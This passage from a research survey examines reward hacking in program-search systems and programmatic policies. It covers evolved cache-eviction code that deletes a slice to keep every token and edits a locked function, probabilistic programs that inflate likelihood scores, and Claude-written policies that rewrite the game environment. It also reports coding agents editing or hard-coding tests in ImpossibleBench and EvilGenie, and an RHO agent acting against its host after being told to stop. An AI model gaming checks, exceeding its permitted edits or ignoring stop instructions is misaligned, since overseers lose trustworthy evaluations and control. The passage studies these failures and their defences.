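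Georgiev and colleagues closed some loopholes in advance. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a program could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders that met very far away, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. For another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later paper that also used AlphaEvolve, describes designing evaluators whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as part of the mathematician's job.

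An evaluator can compute every score correctly and still test too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that works on square grids of any side length, but the evaluator tested only side lengths that are perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. The researchers tested one of them on other side lengths, and its results were inconsistent. This resembles patch overfitting, since the program fully met a specification that covered only some of the cases that mattered.

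### A missing slice in a cache-eviction policy

The most fully documented recent case involves a policy for managing a language model's memory. When a model processes a prompt, it stores data called keys and values for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to generate each new token. With long prompts, this store, called the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy is a program that selects which tokens to keep in the cache.

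In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for eviction policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate had one function that scored the tokens and another that selected which to keep. A language model proposed edits, and the evaluator measured how well a second model performed on part of RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks such as finding a fact buried in a long text. The intended objective was to keep performance high after discarding most of the cache.

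In one experiment, researchers ran four searches of 500 iterations each. The best programs from two of the searches supposedly discarded 88 percent of the model's cache, yet both scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the model with its whole cache. The researchers were suspicious, so they checked which tokens the programs kept and found that both had kept all of them.

The code then showed why. The selection function had originally ended with this line:

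```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

In the evolved programs, it read:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

`np.argpartition` rearranges the positions of all the tokens so that the `k` highest-scoring ones come last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those `k`. If four tokens have scores of 5, 1, 9 and 3, and the budget `k` is 2, `np.argpartition` returns the positions 1, 3, 0, 2 (counting from zero). The slice keeps 0 and 2, the positions of the tokens that scored 5 and 9. Without the slice, all four positions remain and the policy evicts nothing.

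The evaluator had never checked how many tokens came back. Poudel and colleagues restored the slice in both programs and tested them again:

| Policy | RULER score with 88% of the cache discarded |
|---|---|
| Best policy in the study | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed policy | 69.2 |
| First evolved program, slice restored | 68.2 |
| Second evolved program, slice restored | 27.0 |

The exploit had hidden a large difference between the two programs. Scoring has no effect when a policy keeps every token, so a fairly good scoring rule and a very poor one both got 95.6.

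The same thing happened in a longer search, even though the selection function was now supposed to be off limits. Comments in the code marked the region the language model could edit, and the selection function was outside it. But OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention these markers, and the code that applied the model's edits didn't enforce them.

At iteration 1073, the search found a promising program that scored 90.7 on the evaluator's larger test. It used the same three measurements as the study's best policy, which scored 91.2 on the full benchmark at the same level of compression. At iteration 1264, a new program took the lead with 95.6, again the same score as with no compression. The researchers inspected it and found that an edit had removed the slice from the supposedly locked function. The exploit had also led the search to discard the good policy from iteration 1073, which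 the researchers report as the result of that run.

Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to require that a policy selecting individual tokens return exactly the number its budget allows, with no duplicates. A program that breaks this rule is invalid and gets no score. They also propose rejecting edits outside the marked region, which would take about ten lines of code, and telling the language model about the markers.

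Policies that keep whole chunks of text need a looser rule, because a chunk may not fit the budget exactly. The evaluator checks that they return at least one position, that all positions are valid and distinct, and that every prompt in a batch keeps the same number. A program that returned every position could pass these checks, so something else has to limit the number of chunks. The researchers propose a separate check for such programs.

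The exploit was only five characters long and was visible to anyone reading the full program. But the researchers later counted 953 distinct programs in the study's archives, and to study them they used a script that extracted only the editable region of each. Someone who read only that region of the program from iteration 1264 would have missed the exploit, because it was in the part that was not supposed to change.

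### When does a score give an exploit away?

In the cache study, the researchers noticed an implausible score, confirmed that something was wrong by checking the program's behaviour directly, and then found the explanation in its code. EURISKO's heuristic, Feldt's aircraft brakes and GenProg's deleted answer files were discovered in a similar way, when someone investigated a surprisingly good result. In the network problem, an impossible score led the researchers to find a mistake in their own scoring method.

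This only works if people know roughly what a program could score without gaming the objective. Poudel and colleagues could compare their results with an uncompressed model, and Georgiev and colleagues with a proven optimum. Such expectations can be wrong. On one polynomial problem, AlphaEvolve's results fell short of what Georgiev and colleagues thought was achievable, and they discovered that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions.

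A high score doesn't reveal gaming when a program that met the objective would earn the same score, as with GenProg's patches and the puzzle about the guards. A smaller exploit might also go unnoticed. ChunkKV scores 69.2 when it keeps 12 percent of the cache and 90.8 when it keeps 25 percent. If a faulty program chose tokens as ChunkKV does but kept 25 percent instead of the required 12, it would look like a breakthrough, because it would beat the study's best policy by about six points and still score well below the uncompressed model. Counting the tokens would expose the error immediately, but a person reading the code would have to notice that the budget was wrong.

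The published record probably overstates how often exploits can be detected from their scores. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers had submitted. Dharna and colleagues got 16 of their 26 accounts directly from the scientists involved and took the rest from interviews and publications. Such collections contain only exploits that somebody noticed, and an absurdly high score is easier to notice than a slightly inflated one.

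## Does a restricted programming language rule exploits out?

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language that limits which policies a search can produce. If no program in the language can contain a given exploit, nobody has to detect it. The sketch that Verma and colleagues wrote for their racing car is an example of a DSL.

A restricted language can prevent an exploit because a search can only return programs that its language can express. If the cleaning robot's language has no `DROP`, for example, no search can produce `churn`, however strong it is. This protection doesn't depend on anyone reading the program or noticing an odd score.

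It is hard to know whether a language excludes every exploit of a particular reward, and hard to make sure that programs stay within the language.

### Hackability depends on the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues worked out part of the theory. In their definition, whether a proxy reward and a true reward are hackable depends on which policies are available. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the value of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if switching from some π in the set to another, π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

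J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The choice of language matters because the same two rewards can be unhackable on a small set of policies and hackable on a larger one.

The paper's example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0), while the owner values cleaning the other two rooms more (2 points against 1). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

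That second proxy is safe only if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. It fails if the robot can also flip a coin to decide whether to clean a room. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 point on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic only when the coin lands heads, earns an average of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The attic-only plan therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner likes it less.

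Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose each action with any probability, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones. If a designer can adjust every probability freely, the policy can change slightly in any direction, and unless one of the two exceptions applies, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

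If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. The proxy may tie two policies when the true reward ranks one higher, but it never reverses their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small oversight in this theorem. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy's counts form a point, and the theorem holds only if these points do not all lie on one line, so it never applies to a set of two policies.

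If an environment has finitely many states and actions, a language of deterministic programs can express only finitely many distinct policies, so a safe proxy is possible. The same holds for neural networks restricted to deterministic policies, because the set of all deterministic policies in such an environment is finite. Programs with adjustable probabilities can form an infinite set that doesn't contain every small change to its policies. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set that allows a safe proxy and another that does not.

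These theorems also take the environment as given, but many searches run in a slightly inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found no matching guarantee for simulators on finite sets of policies. Its positive result instead requires a limit on how far ahead the policy plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state. When 1/(1 − γ) is less than √(ε/δ), a policy that scores more than ε higher than another in the simulator cannot score more than ε lower in reality. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, this rules out only reversals of more than 1 point, out of a possible total of 100. The bound is the same for every set of policies, so choosing a smaller language does not improve it.

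### Three programs

Suppose a cleaning robot is programmed in a language with instructions for waiting, moving and collecting. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only two programs, `idle` and `clean`. The designer then adds an instruction for emptying the bin, which makes a third program possible.

| Program | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| `idle` | 0 | 0 |
| `clean` | 3 | 3 |
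| `drop_and_collect` | 9 | 1 |

The first two programs form an unhackable set because `clean` scores higher on both the proxy and the true reward. Adding `drop_and_collect` makes the set hackable, because switching to it from `clean` raises the proxy return from 3 to 9 but lowers the true return from 3 to 1. A search that used to select `clean` will now select the exploit, even though the designer has not changed the reward.

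The finite-set theorem applies to all three programs together because only one of them ever drops anything, so their visit counts don't lie on a line. A safe proxy therefore exists. One example gives 3 points to `clean` and none to the other two, as a reward for a spotless floor at the end of the run might do. It scores `idle` and `drop_and_collect` equally despite the small difference between them, but it never ranks a worse program above a better one.

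The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists for each true reward, but the designer's proxy, which assigns 0, 3 and 9, is not one of them. The proof finds a safe proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie. This is little help to the designer, who would not need a proxy if they could write down the true reward.

A set of policies can also be unhackable without containing a good one. The set containing only `idle` and `drop_and_collect` is unhackable because both rewards are higher for `drop_and_collect`. If the designer left out the instruction for moving, so that `clean` couldn't be written, the reward would pass the test and the robot would spend its time dropping and collecting dirt. Skalse and colleagues also caution that their definition is strict, so rewards can count as hackable even if no search ever reaches the policies that make them so.

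To rely on a restricted language, then, a designer needs a proof about that particular language and that particular reward.

### A language with a proof

In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) give such a proof for one kind of exploit. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write probabilistic programs, which describe how data could have arisen by chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability a program assigned to the data, so programs that explained the data better should have earned more.

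In their main experiment, the data were three values that could each be 0 or 1, like three coin flips. In simplified notation, an honest program looks like this:

```
p = sample(uniform(0, 1))
observe(flips, coin(p))
```

It treats the coin's bias as unknown and scores the flips accordingly. Three heads get a probability of 1/4, and the probabilities of all eight possible results add up to 1. No result can have a probability above 1, so no honest score can exceed zero. An exploit needs one more line:

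```
add_to_score(10)
```

The score for three heads rises from −1.4 to 8.6, although the program explains the flips no better than before. The eight "probabilities" now add up to about 22,000 instead of 1.

Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as writing a program whose probabilities do not add up to 1. Their checks found such programs by the fifth training step in both runs, and the most extreme rewards were between 7 and 20. About 4 percent of the valid programs used the construct that adds to the score. In some of these, the extra term was labelled "regularisation", the name of a legitimate statistical technique.

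The researchers then designed a language with three restrictions. A program must observe each data point exactly once before doing anything else with it, may not add arbitrary amounts to the score, and may not add two probability distributions together, which would give a total above 1. They proved that no program in this language can hack the likelihood. Each data point contributes one factor, each factor is a proper probability distribution, and nothing else can change the score, so the total is always 1.

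Within this language, a program's expected score on new data rises exactly when its distribution gets closer to the true one. This is the strongest form of the prevention argument, because it links the reward to the intended objective for every program the search could write, including those nobody has thought of.

A restricted language also excludes some legitimate models. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 existing models in Stan, a popular probabilistic language, and used a language model to translate them into a restricted version of Stan. They found that 62 percent could be expressed in it unchanged or with mechanical edits, and projected that two additions to the restricted version would raise this to 79.5 percent. Statisticians have good reasons to use some of the forbidden constructs, for example to include expert knowledge as an extra term in the score.

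The proof also covers only the exploit it defines, so it does not rule out numerical overflow, which gave Feldt's aircraft brakes their perfect scores. It applies only to programs that stay inside the language. For PyMC, a Python library, the researchers wrote a checker that rejected all 20 exploits in a test collection. They point out that no such checker can be complete, because Python code can alter its own objects while it runs.

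### When a policy can write to the environment

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) shows how this weakness can affect policies. Language models wrote Python policies for two grid games. In one, Cleanup, each of ten agents earns a point for every apple it collects. Apples grow back only when a nearby river is clean enough, and an agent loses a point each time it fires a beam that removes waste.

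Each policy receives the live environment object, the data structure that stores the agents' positions, the apples and the waste. The system parses the program to block dangerous operations such as file and network access, then runs it for 50 steps to catch errors. The prompt lists the attributes a policy can read, but nothing prevents the policy from changing them. For example, `env.waste[3, 5]` looks up whether one cell is polluted, while `env.waste[:] = False` cleans the whole river without penalty.

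Banning assignments of this kind would not be enough, because a program could give the array another name first or call a method that fills it with new values.

Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment and write policies that exploited it. The model wrote five, and all passed the syntax checks and the trial run. Gallego then gave each policy to a single agent, while the other nine ran either a simple program that walks to the nearest apple or an optimised one that also cleans the river.

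| What the agent's program does | Reward among simple agents | Reward among optimised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plays normally | 17 | 104 |
| Teleports onto apples | 34 | 1000 |
| Disables its rivals | 103 | 103 |
| Removes all waste | 765 | 765 |
| Makes apples appear | 999 | 999 |
| Combines attacks | 1000 | 1000 |

The largest rewards are 59 times the normal one, which amounts to an apple at nearly every step of a 1,000-step run. Some of the attacks depend heavily on what the other agents do. Teleporting only doubles the reward among simple agents, because few apples grow beside a polluted river, but it raises the reward far more when other agents clean the river. Disabling the agents that clean gains nothing, because nobody is left to do it.

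Gallego also measured how well the group did as a whole. Both attacks improved these social metrics, because removing waste and creating apples help every agent. The attack that created apples raised efficiency, the group's total reward per step, to 5.99, compared with an average of 2.75 for the best ordinary method. Someone who used the social metrics as a second check on the reward would have been even more convinced that the exploit was a real improvement.

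Gallego saw no evidence of such behaviour when language models wrote policies without being asked for exploits. Those runs had only three rounds of revision and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not the model that wrote the attacks. The experiment shows that a language model can find these exploits when asked, but not how often a long search would find them unprompted.

### What a read-only interface costs

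Gallego mentions three standard defences. The system can give the policy a read-only version of the environment, compare a fingerprint of the game's state before and after each call, or run the policy in a separate process that can return only an action.

A programming language can also enforce the restriction by itself. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes how to do this in Haskell, where a function's type specifies which effects the function may have on the outside world. A designer can define a small language inside Haskell that offers only the permitted effects, and a compiler setting called Safe Haskell excludes features that could bypass the types. A policy whose type only lets it take an observation and return an action then cannot clean the river directly.

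Gallego argues that such defences face a deeper tension, because the access a policy needs to find paths and divide up territory also lets it cheat. The conflict seems milder for these five attacks, because they all write to the map, while path-finding only needs to read it. Giving the policy a read-only copy of the map should stop the attacks and leave path-finding intact, though it would take some extra computing time.

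The conflict is real when the information itself makes cheating possible. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured it with coding agents in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of one set of these tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

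Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and restored the honest performance. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or return a specially built object that counts as equal to anything.

A DSL could remove the second of these tricks by leaving out the ability to define new kinds of object, which few policies need. It couldn't stop a program from recognising a test without also leaving out `if` statements and constants. Restricting the language protects against exploits that need unusual instructions without ruling out many useful policies, but many exploits use the same instructions as programs that do the task as intended. For example, the cleaning robot's `sweep` program earned 100 points from a glossy tile using ordinary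 instructions such as `COLLECT`.

The restriction must also cover whatever writes the policy. In *RHO* (2026), a system for evolving robot controllers, each finished policy acts through a narrow set of basic commands, but the coding agent that writes it can edit files and run shell commands. The paper warns that this lets a candidate read the evaluator's internals or store ready-made solutions to particular trials. In preliminary runs, one agent that had instructions to stop took actions against the host system instead. The cache-eviction search had a similar weakness, since it rewrote code outside its permitted region.

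### Does the credit belong to the language?

Papers on programmatic policies often report that programs cope better than neural networks with situations not seen in training. If the restricted language causes this advantage, that is a reason to expect such languages to produce better behaviour in general. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined the experiments of four such papers and found that much of the advantage had other causes. In the car-racing experiments, changing the reward to make networks drive more slowly was enough for most of the successful ones to finish unseen tracks.

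Another of the four papers used Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around and picks up markers. Its policies were trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 squares and tested on grids of 100 by 100. The programs received input only from the squares around the robot, while one of the neural networks received the entire grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler network with the same input as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The table gives average returns on the large grids, where 1 is a perfect score.

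| Task | Programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the narrower view, the network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more, but no method solved Harvester on the large grid. In Maze, for example, an agent that sees only nearby squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

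The results on a parking task were less clear. Two of 30 finite-state controllers got out of the parking space from all 100 test positions, and none of 15 neural networks did. But the networks succeeded slightly more often on average, at 18 percent against 16 percent for the controllers, and neither kind of policy was reliable.

Rajabpour and colleagues think that programs have a real advantage on problems that need data structures such as queues. They built a maze with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work, and used a language model to search for Python programs. This produced breadth-first search, a standard path-finding algorithm, which solved both small and large mazes. Their neural network averaged about 0.1 on both. They ran the program search only once, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares as it explores.

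A DSL usually limits what the policy can sense and do, and it often weakens the search too. When a program fails to exploit its reward, an experimenter can find out which of these changes was responsible by giving a neural network the same sensors and actions. Removing `DROP` from the robot's controls would stop both a program and a network from dropping dirt, and a read-only copy of Cleanup would stop both from altering the game.

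Some restrictions do depend on the policy being a program. Karwowski and colleagues' proof relies on rules such as "observe each data point exactly once", which a compiler can check line by line. Such rules can't be applied to a neural network's weights because weights have no lines of code.

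## Does readable code make an exploit easier to find?

Researchers have found real faults in learned policies by reading them, including a previously unnoticed one in Pong, one of the most studied video games in the field. But the faults they needed the code to find were cases of goal misgeneralization. The same experiments also produced specification gaming, which anyone watching the agent play could have seen.

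### A Pong player that ignored the ball

The Pong case comes from Delfosse and colleagues. Their system, SCoBots, splits a policy into stages that a person can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, using functions that people chose in advance. A small neural network learns to pick actions from these quantities, and VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree.

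To explain an action, the researchers trace one game state's path through the tree. In a skiing game, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball.

The agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle was odd, because the agent usually won easily. Relying on the paddle worked because it follows the ball with only a slight delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

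The researchers tested the hypothesis they had formed from the tree by changing the game. In one version, the opponent still played but was invisible. The SCoBots agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary neural networks trained on the screen's pixels.

The researchers had already examined those networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from a competent player. But an importance map shows only that an object matters, not how the network uses it.

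To fix the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent.

This is good evidence that a readable policy can reveal something other tools miss. The tree even helped expose a fault in networks that had been trained separately. However, the tree was only part of what made this possible. The repair changed the small network's inputs before distillation, so it required named inputs but not a tree. And because a distilled tree can differ from its network, the researchers needed the test with the invisible opponent to learn whether the networks had the same fault.

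### Which faults were gaming?

The Pong agent's score collapsed when the opponent disappeared, so its fault was goal misgeneralization and not gaming.

In DistShift, a small grid world with lava, SYMPOL learned a decision tree that follows walls. Each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is at a certain position in the agent's three-by-three view. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* reports that the tree had learned to keep an empty space on the agent's left and to avoid stepping into lava, but not how to get around lava. The researchers then moved the goal and the lava to confirm that the agent would get stuck. When they retrained it with random positions, the new tree recognised the goal and solved the varied levels without any change to the reward.

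In Kangaroo, another Atari game, Delfosse and colleagues' agents did game the specification. According to the game's instructions, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and the agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without guidance, SCoBots averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035, but did not complete the level.

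When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level and averaged 4,050 points. So a search can settle on an exploit, in this case punching, that isn't the best way to score.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case in Seaquest, a submarine game. The manual tells players to retrieve divers, but the agents were rewarded for killing enemies and not for each diver they collected. The agents fought sharks and did not bring the divers to the surface. The researchers' system, INTERPRETER, had distilled the policy into a Python program, so they could correct it by adding two lines at the top:

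```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.6 percent before the edit. The edit changed the policy but not the faulty reward, so another search using the same reward could produce the same behaviour.

In the skiing game, an attempt to fix the reward created a new exploit. The game rewards passing between pairs of flags only at the end of a run, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which actions led to the reward. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. With both added rewards, the agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −4,336 for people and −17,098 for random play. The researchers had written the first added reward themselves, as a one-line formula, and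 still did not foresee that the agent would learn to stop.

| Case | What the agent did | Type of fault | Visible in ordinary play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Placed its paddle according to the opponent's paddle | Goal misgeneralization | No |
| DistShift | Followed the wall | Goal misgeneralization | No |
| Kangaroo | Punched monkeys and left the joey | Specification gaming | Yes |
| Seaquest | Fought sharks and left the divers | Specification gaming | Yes |
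| Skiing, first added reward | Stopped between the flags | Specification gaming | Yes |

A misgeneralized rule produces the right behaviour until conditions change, so watching the agent in familiar conditions doesn't reveal the flaw. An agent that games its specification scores by misbehaving, so the misbehaviour is visible in every ordinary run. In Seaquest and Kangaroo, Kohler and colleagues first noticed that the quantities most important to their programs did not include the divers or the joey. They then watched the neural networks and the programs play, and saw both kinds of agent fighting sharks and monkeys.

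Reading the code is more useful when the behaviour is hard to watch. A video of a cache-eviction policy, for example, would mean little to anyone. Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently during tests, so watching the tests would have been misleading. Even so, the cache-eviction researchers confirmed their exploit from the programs' behaviour before reading the code.

### What made these policies easy to read

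Most of the agents in these studies received unusually clean inputs. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects' positions from the game's memory using a nearly perfect extractor. They also tested noisier inputs, with 5 percent of objects missing and random position errors of about three pixels. The agents did about as well in every game except Kangaroo, but they used neural networks to choose their actions, so the experiment does not show how readable a tree trained on noisy inputs would be.

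People had also named the inputs. A condition about `Enemy.y` is informative because someone chose to give the policy the height of an object called "Enemy". If the policy received 200 unnamed numbers instead, the tree would have the same structure but mean almost nothing to a reader.

The choice of inputs can hide a fault too. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list of objects in Seaquest leaves out the oxygen bar, the agent cannot learn to act on its oxygen level. Oxygen would not appear in the resulting program, and a reader who didn't know the game would have no reason to look for it.

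A program's size also affects how easily people can read it. Many of INTERPRETER's programs had between 16 and 64 nodes, and SYMPOL's trees were about as small. The SYMPOL paper contrasts its trees with VIPER's, which had about 1,000 nodes and which it describes as suitable for systematic verification but not for reading. Delfosse and colleagues displayed single paths from their trees and listed shallower trees as a possible improvement.

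Finally, the readers knew what to look for. DistShift is designed to test for misgeneralization, so someone inspecting a DistShift policy already suspects that it may ignore the goal. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the researchers had the game manuals, which state the intended objective. Someone who writes a new reward may have nothing like this to give a reviewer.

None of these studies compared reviewers who had the program with reviewers who did not, so they do not measure how much the code improves the chance of finding a fault. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted to measure this. The researchers built simulated cars that drive normally until a certain event occurs, then switch to a second policy, such as trying to hit other cars. Participants had to work out which event triggered the change. But neural networks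 controlled the cars, and participants used explanation tools to investigate them instead of reading code. A similar study of exploits could give one group the program and the other only recordings.

### How well do people understand these programs?

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare INTERPRETER's Pong policy with policies from three other systems, including SCoBots. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, follow how the policy used them, check that it acted for the right reasons, and correct it. INTERPRETER scored highest on all four questions.

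Under the study's instructions, participants did not have to read the policies carefully, only understand the principle of each. The study therefore measured how readable the policies seemed rather than what people could find in them.

The study could have tested whether readers notice a real fault by asking participants to find one the researchers already knew about. One of the six conditions in INTERPRETER's published Pong program tests the height of the opponent's paddle. When the researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, the program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball. The original condition isn't obviously wrong, since a good player might well look at where the opponent is.

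The paper also uses running speed as a rough measure of interpretability. Its Python programs took about 79 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 466 for the neural networks. Speed has little to do with finding exploits, since `churn` runs as fast as `sweep`.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis tested understanding more directly in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*. Participants read programs for Karel, a grid-world robot, or MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. They rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5, then watched several videos and chose the one that matched the program.

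One of the Karel programs solves a maze:

```
while noMarkersPresent
    if rightIsClear
        turnRight
    else
        while not frontIsClear
            turnLeft
    move
```

The robot turns right whenever it can. Otherwise it turns left until the way ahead is clear, and then it moves forward. Even with a program this short, only 69 percent of answers picked the correct video.

| Karel program | Average rating (1 to 5) | Correct video chosen | Language-model score (0 to 1) |
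|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 4.25 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 69% | 0.63 |
| TopOff | 3.09 | 31% | 0.05 |
| FourCorners | 2.94 | 56% | 0.01 |
| Seeder | 2.53 | 66% | 0.02 |

The 33 Karel participants were fairly experienced, rating their programming skill at 2.7 out of 4 on average. Their impressions did not always match their understanding. They gave Seeder the lowest rating, but chose its video correctly about as often as Maze's. Some said they could easily rule out the wrong videos for Seeder, so that result may overstate how well they understood the program.

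The 60 MicroRTS participants were less experienced, at 1.8 out of 4. They chose the right video 56 and 59 percent of the time for two ordinary programs. Bashir and colleagues also showed them versions with extra code that did nothing. Average ratings fell from 3.9 to 3.4 for one program and 3.2 for the other. Correct answers fell to 49 and 40 percent, although that drop was not statistically significant. Programs found by search can contain such useless code, because a search that rewards only the score does not penalize it.

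These programs did what they appeared to do, and the participants had read a tutorial on the language. To find an exploit, the reader must also compare the program's behaviour with an intention that may not be written down.

### Scoring readability with language models

The last column of the table comes from a method called LINT, which Bashir and colleagues designed as a cheap substitute for user studies. It works as follows:

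1. A language model receives the program and describes its behaviour in ordinary language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. A second model checks that the description follows these rules.
3. A third model tries to rebuild the program from the description alone.
4. The score is the proportion of game states in which the original and rebuilt programs choose the same action.

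The researchers used GPT-4 for every role and averaged several attempts. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, tested it on programs deliberately made hard to read. In one test in the later paper, GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary C programs but none of ten obfuscated ones, which had won a contest for unreadable code. For MicroRTS policies, adding useless code lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.58.

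The scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS, and more weakly with choosing the right video, at 0.20 and 0.13. GPT-4's direct ratings of the programs had almost no correlation with people's ratings for Karel and a slightly negative one for MicroRTS.

A high LINT score also doesn't mean that a program is safe. One model could describe `churn` as "the robot picks up an item if there is one, and otherwise puts one down", and another could rebuild it exactly from that sentence, so `churn` would get a perfect score. The description would still help a person who knows that the robot is supposed to clean, because it states the exploit in plain words.

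Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT, a measure of readability, as an objective for a search. The search might game the measure by finding programs for which the first model writes descriptions that allow an exact reconstruction but mean nothing to people.

### Can a language model review the code?

A search may produce thousands of programs, far more than people can read. A language model can read them all if they are in a form it can understand, which gives programs an advantage over neural networks.

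*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three automatic ways of catching coding agents that cheat. Its benchmark contains 154 difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, an agent works in a folder with the instructions, a file for its solution, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can read and edit all of these files, so it can copy the expected answers into its solution or change the tests.

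The first method withheld up to ten tests, and at most 30 percent of the total, then ran them after the agent finished. The second looked for changes to the test files. The third gave a language model the problem statement and the final solution, and asked whether the solution was legitimate. People then reviewed the solutions that any method flagged.

The researchers distinguish reward hacking, such as hard-coding answers, from heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem. A heuristic solution might, for example, solve small cases by brute force and always print 0 for large ones. The researchers also separate nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some valid answers or contradict the instructions, from the other 145.

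The table shows the results for OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The figures for the language-model judge cover only Codex and Claude Code.

| Method | What it flagged | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 solutions, of which 7 were reward hacking, 3 were heuristics and 4 were honest attempts | Three heuristic solutions that passed every test, and some hard-coded ones that failed even the visible tests |
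| Changes to test files | A few edits and deletions by Gemini, all alongside correct solutions | All the hard-coded answers |
| GPT-5 as judge | One false alarm on ordinary problems and two on ambiguous ones | No known cases on ordinary problems and two on ambiguous ones |

The held-out tests wrongly rejected the four honest attempts and wrongly accepted the three heuristic solutions. Each honest attempt failed just one held-out test, because it was too slow or missed an unusual case. The heuristic solutions passed because the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Held-out tests generally have this weakness, since they usually come from the same source as the visible ones.

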